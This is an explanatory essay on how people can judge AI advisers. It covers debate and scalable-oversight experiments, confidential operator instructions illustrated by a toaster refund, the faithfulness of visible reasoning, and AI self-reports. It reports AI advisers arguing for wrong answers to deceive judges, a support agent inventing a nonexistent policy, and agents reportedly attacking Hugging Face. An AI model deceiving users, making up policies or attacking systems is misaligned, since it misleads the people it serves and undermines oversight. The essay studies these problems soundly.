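*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories, with AI advisers and both people and AI models as judges. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each study.

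| Study | Judges | Advisers | No adviser | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | About 50 (guessing) | 74 | 84 |
| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | About 50 (guessing) | 80 | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues | People | GPT-4 Turbo | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | GPT-4 Turbo | 48 | 54 | 76 |

The second row is odd. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 argued alone for the wrong answer (87 per cent) than for the right one (74 per cent), because GPT-4 was bad at lying in 2023. Users should not count on AI systems being this bad at lying today. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became less accurate as a lone adviser became more persuasive, but more accurate as two advisers arguing opposite sides became more persuasive.

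In tests of how much verified quotations matter, AI judges did best when advisers could only quote, worse when they could quote and argue, and worst when they could only argue. Without quotations, an adviser defending the wrong answer can invent a story in which it is right. A genuine quotation can still mislead by what it leaves out, and a lone adviser has no opponent to quote the missing evidence. Michael and colleagues found that in about half of the mistakes judges made with a lone human adviser, the adviser was dishonest and the judge failed to get the key evidence from them.

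In one respect these experiments are harsher than ordinary life, because a decent assistant is right much more than half the time. This changes the value of cross-examination. Dishonest human advisers fooled the judges 40 per cent of the time, so the judges were right 60 per cent of the time in those cases. If honest and dishonest advisers were equally common, the overall figure of 74 per cent implies that judges were right about 88 per cent of the time with honest ones. With an adviser who is right a share a of the time, a judge who goes by his own impression would then score

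0.88a + 0.60(1 − a),

while a judge who always accepts the answer would score a. Going by impressions is better only if a is below about 0.83. With an adviser who is right 95 per cent of the time, it would bring the judge down to about 87 per cent. The exact threshold means little, since people would be less suspicious of an adviser they knew to be good. But it suggests that users gain more from finding evidence the assistant does not control than from trying to sense whether it is telling the truth.

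*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine sets of questions, with AI models as the judges. Judges did better with two opposed advisers than with one on all nine sets. When the text was hidden from the judges, all but the weakest also did better with two advisers than with none. Giving the judge the text worked even better, so an operator who can show users a document should show it. When the advisers were more capable than the judge but had no extra information, debate helped little or not at all compared with letting the judge answer alone.

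Another test used a lone adviser that chose its own side, as a real assistant does. When the texts were hidden from the judges, it chose correctly 88 per cent of the time. But the judges were equally convinced when it chose wrongly, so their approval was almost no guide to whether its answer was right.

### Do the results hold for newer models?

Later work with human judges has also found an advantage for two advisers over one. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent among people who heard two sides, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent among those who heard one adviser. Hearing only one adviser also made some people more confident in wrong beliefs.

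Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a much stronger adviser, Claude Opus 4.5, on questions about unfamiliar technology. They arranged for roughly half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a single adviser made no clear difference. The improvement is real, but 57.6 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers. Results were mixed when AI models were the judges, and debate may have made one of them worse.

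Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest why adding a critic helps some AI judges and not others. On programming and logic problems, the critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, once the critic had spoken, the judge checked much less and treated the objection as testimony. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Neither they nor Carro and colleagues hid a text from the judges, so both studies mainly concern differences in skill.

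Having two advisers debate each other may not be the best arrangement. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that AI judges did better in 10 of 12 comparisons when the advisers worked to resolve their disagreement than when they debated.

All this is of limited use to the bank's customer, who has only one adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is relying on a lone adviser, which was the worse condition in most of these experiments. She cannot fix this by opening a second chatbot that lacks the file, but the bank could give a second model the same file and ask it to find mistakes in the first one's answer. The bank might not need a full debate between the models, because Elasky and colleagues found that a single independent critique brought most of the benefit.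 But if the second model had the same confidential instructions, any flaws in them would affect its critique too.

### A refund policy the assistant cannot show

Operators often have ordinary reasons to keep instructions confidential. A shop may not want rivals to copy them, or fraudsters to learn which refund claims it checks. The main developers allow this confidentiality within limits they publish.

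Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets Claude decline to show its instructions or to say which model a product uses. An operator can give it another name and personality. But Claude may not deny being Claude, or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. It should tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot say why, so that they can go elsewhere. It should basically never lie or create a false impression with technically true statements, so it may refuse to show its instructions but should not claim to have none. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, also lets an assistant refuse to reveal confidential instructions, but its 2025 versions forbid lying about them or making up false ones.

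These rules describe how developers want their models to behave. Training does not guarantee that behavior, and a customer may not know whose model she is talking to.

Suppose a woman's £60 toaster stops working after three weeks. The shop's AI assistant tells her that its policy forbids a refund and that it cannot share the policy. Under either set of rules, the assistant may withhold the text, but it may not say the policy forbids a refund if its instructions only tell it to offer a repair first.

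The statement could still be false. The assistant may have misread a policy about unwanted goods, or made the policy up. In April 2025, an AI support agent at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, told customers about a one-device rule that did not exist. Or the shop may have written a false instruction, which the assistant repeats without detecting that it is false. The developer's honesty rules offer little protection against that, because the model, like the customer, cannot check the instructions against the shop's real policy.

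Suppose, using invented numbers, that she thought there was a 40 per cent chance that the policy ruled out her refund. The assistant would say it did 95 per cent of the time if that were true, and 20 per cent of the time if it were not, because of all these errors together. The likelihood ratio is 4.75, so she should now be about 76 per cent sure that the policy is against her. The remaining 24 per cent chance that £60 is available is worth about £14 on average if a human employee would correct the mistake, so a ten-minute phone call is probably worthwhile.

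Before calling, she can ask the assistant questions it could answer without showing her the text, such as whether the policy treats faulty goods differently from unwanted ones, whether it forbids refunds or only stops the assistant from giving them, and who can make an exception. She can also compare the answers with the returns page on the shop's website. If the two conflict, the page is at least a public statement by the shop.

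A shop's AI assistant may be an authority on what the shop's policy says, because it has access to the policy. But even a genuine policy may not settle what the shop owes a customer, because many countries give buyers of faulty goods legal rights that a shop cannot remove. The assistant has no special access to those rights, which are set out in law that anyone can read. The shop also cannot easily disown what its assistant tells a customer. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay compensation after its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares.

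### When visible reasoning looks like a view inside

Many assistants show a chain of thought, or a summary of one, while they work. The toaster customer might read that the assistant is checking the purchase date, reviewing the returns policy and considering exceptions. This seems to let the customer see the model's internal states, the last row of the table.

Lack and colleagues argue that an AI system's visible reasoning shows users much less about how it reached an answer than people think. The text does help models reach better answers, but research has found that it does not always reflect how they arrived at them. Users may also see only a summary by a smaller model, or a label such as "analysing". Because the text reads like a person thinking, people may credit the system with an understanding they cannot see, and then defer to it on matters well beyond the task it did well. On Lack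 and colleagues' account, visible reasoning makes the system look like something one could defer to, and the impression that it knows more than they do then leads people to defer. They do not claim that visible reasoning always increases deference.

They argue this but did not test it in an experiment. Their conclusion, that people should actively discourage asking models to give users reasons, goes too far. A user can check many of the steps herself. If the displayed reasoning dates the purchase to March and her receipt is from May, she has found a mistake that she could not have found from a bare refusal. Investigators also relied largely on the reasoning of OpenAI's agents to learn why the agents attacked Hugging Face, though the investigators had far more of it than any customer sees. She should not conclude from a line about reviewing the policy that the assistant opened the policy.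 The operator can check that in its records of which files the assistant retrieved.

### What an assistant says about its own states

The authority of an assistant's reports about itself seems to come entirely from access, since nobody else appears to be in a position to know. *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025) distinguishes four kinds of self-report: reports about how the assistant operates ("I'm uncertain about this"), about its preferences or policies ("I would prefer not to write that"), about something like feelings ("I find this interesting"), and about conscious experience.

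Users and developers can test what an AI system says about its confidence and abilities. If an assistant says it is 80 per cent sure, someone can count how often it is right when it says so, as with a weather forecaster. If it says it cannot open a file, the operator knows whether it has permission. Claims about preferences are partly testable too, by watching what the system chooses. There is no agreed test for conscious experience, and measuring the model's internal numbers does not provide one.

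Petruzella describes a "credibility trap". If developers train a system to deny being conscious, its denials may only show that the training worked, and the same goes for systems trained to claim consciousness or to sound unsure. Such a system may give the same answer whatever the truth is. Training need not determine the answer completely, so the system's statements may be worth something as evidence, but outsiders have little idea how much.

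Petruzella also accuses people of inconsistency because they argue with chatbots about facts, accept their corrections and cite them, but dismiss everything they say about inner experience. He asks only that people evaluate such statements fairly, not that they believe them. This is reasonable, though a fair evaluation may well leave their views unchanged, because people can check a chatbot's record on factual claims but not on claims about experience. A user who was unsure whether the system feels anything should remain about as unsure whether it says yes or no, particularly if the operator sells companionship and wrote the system's instructions.
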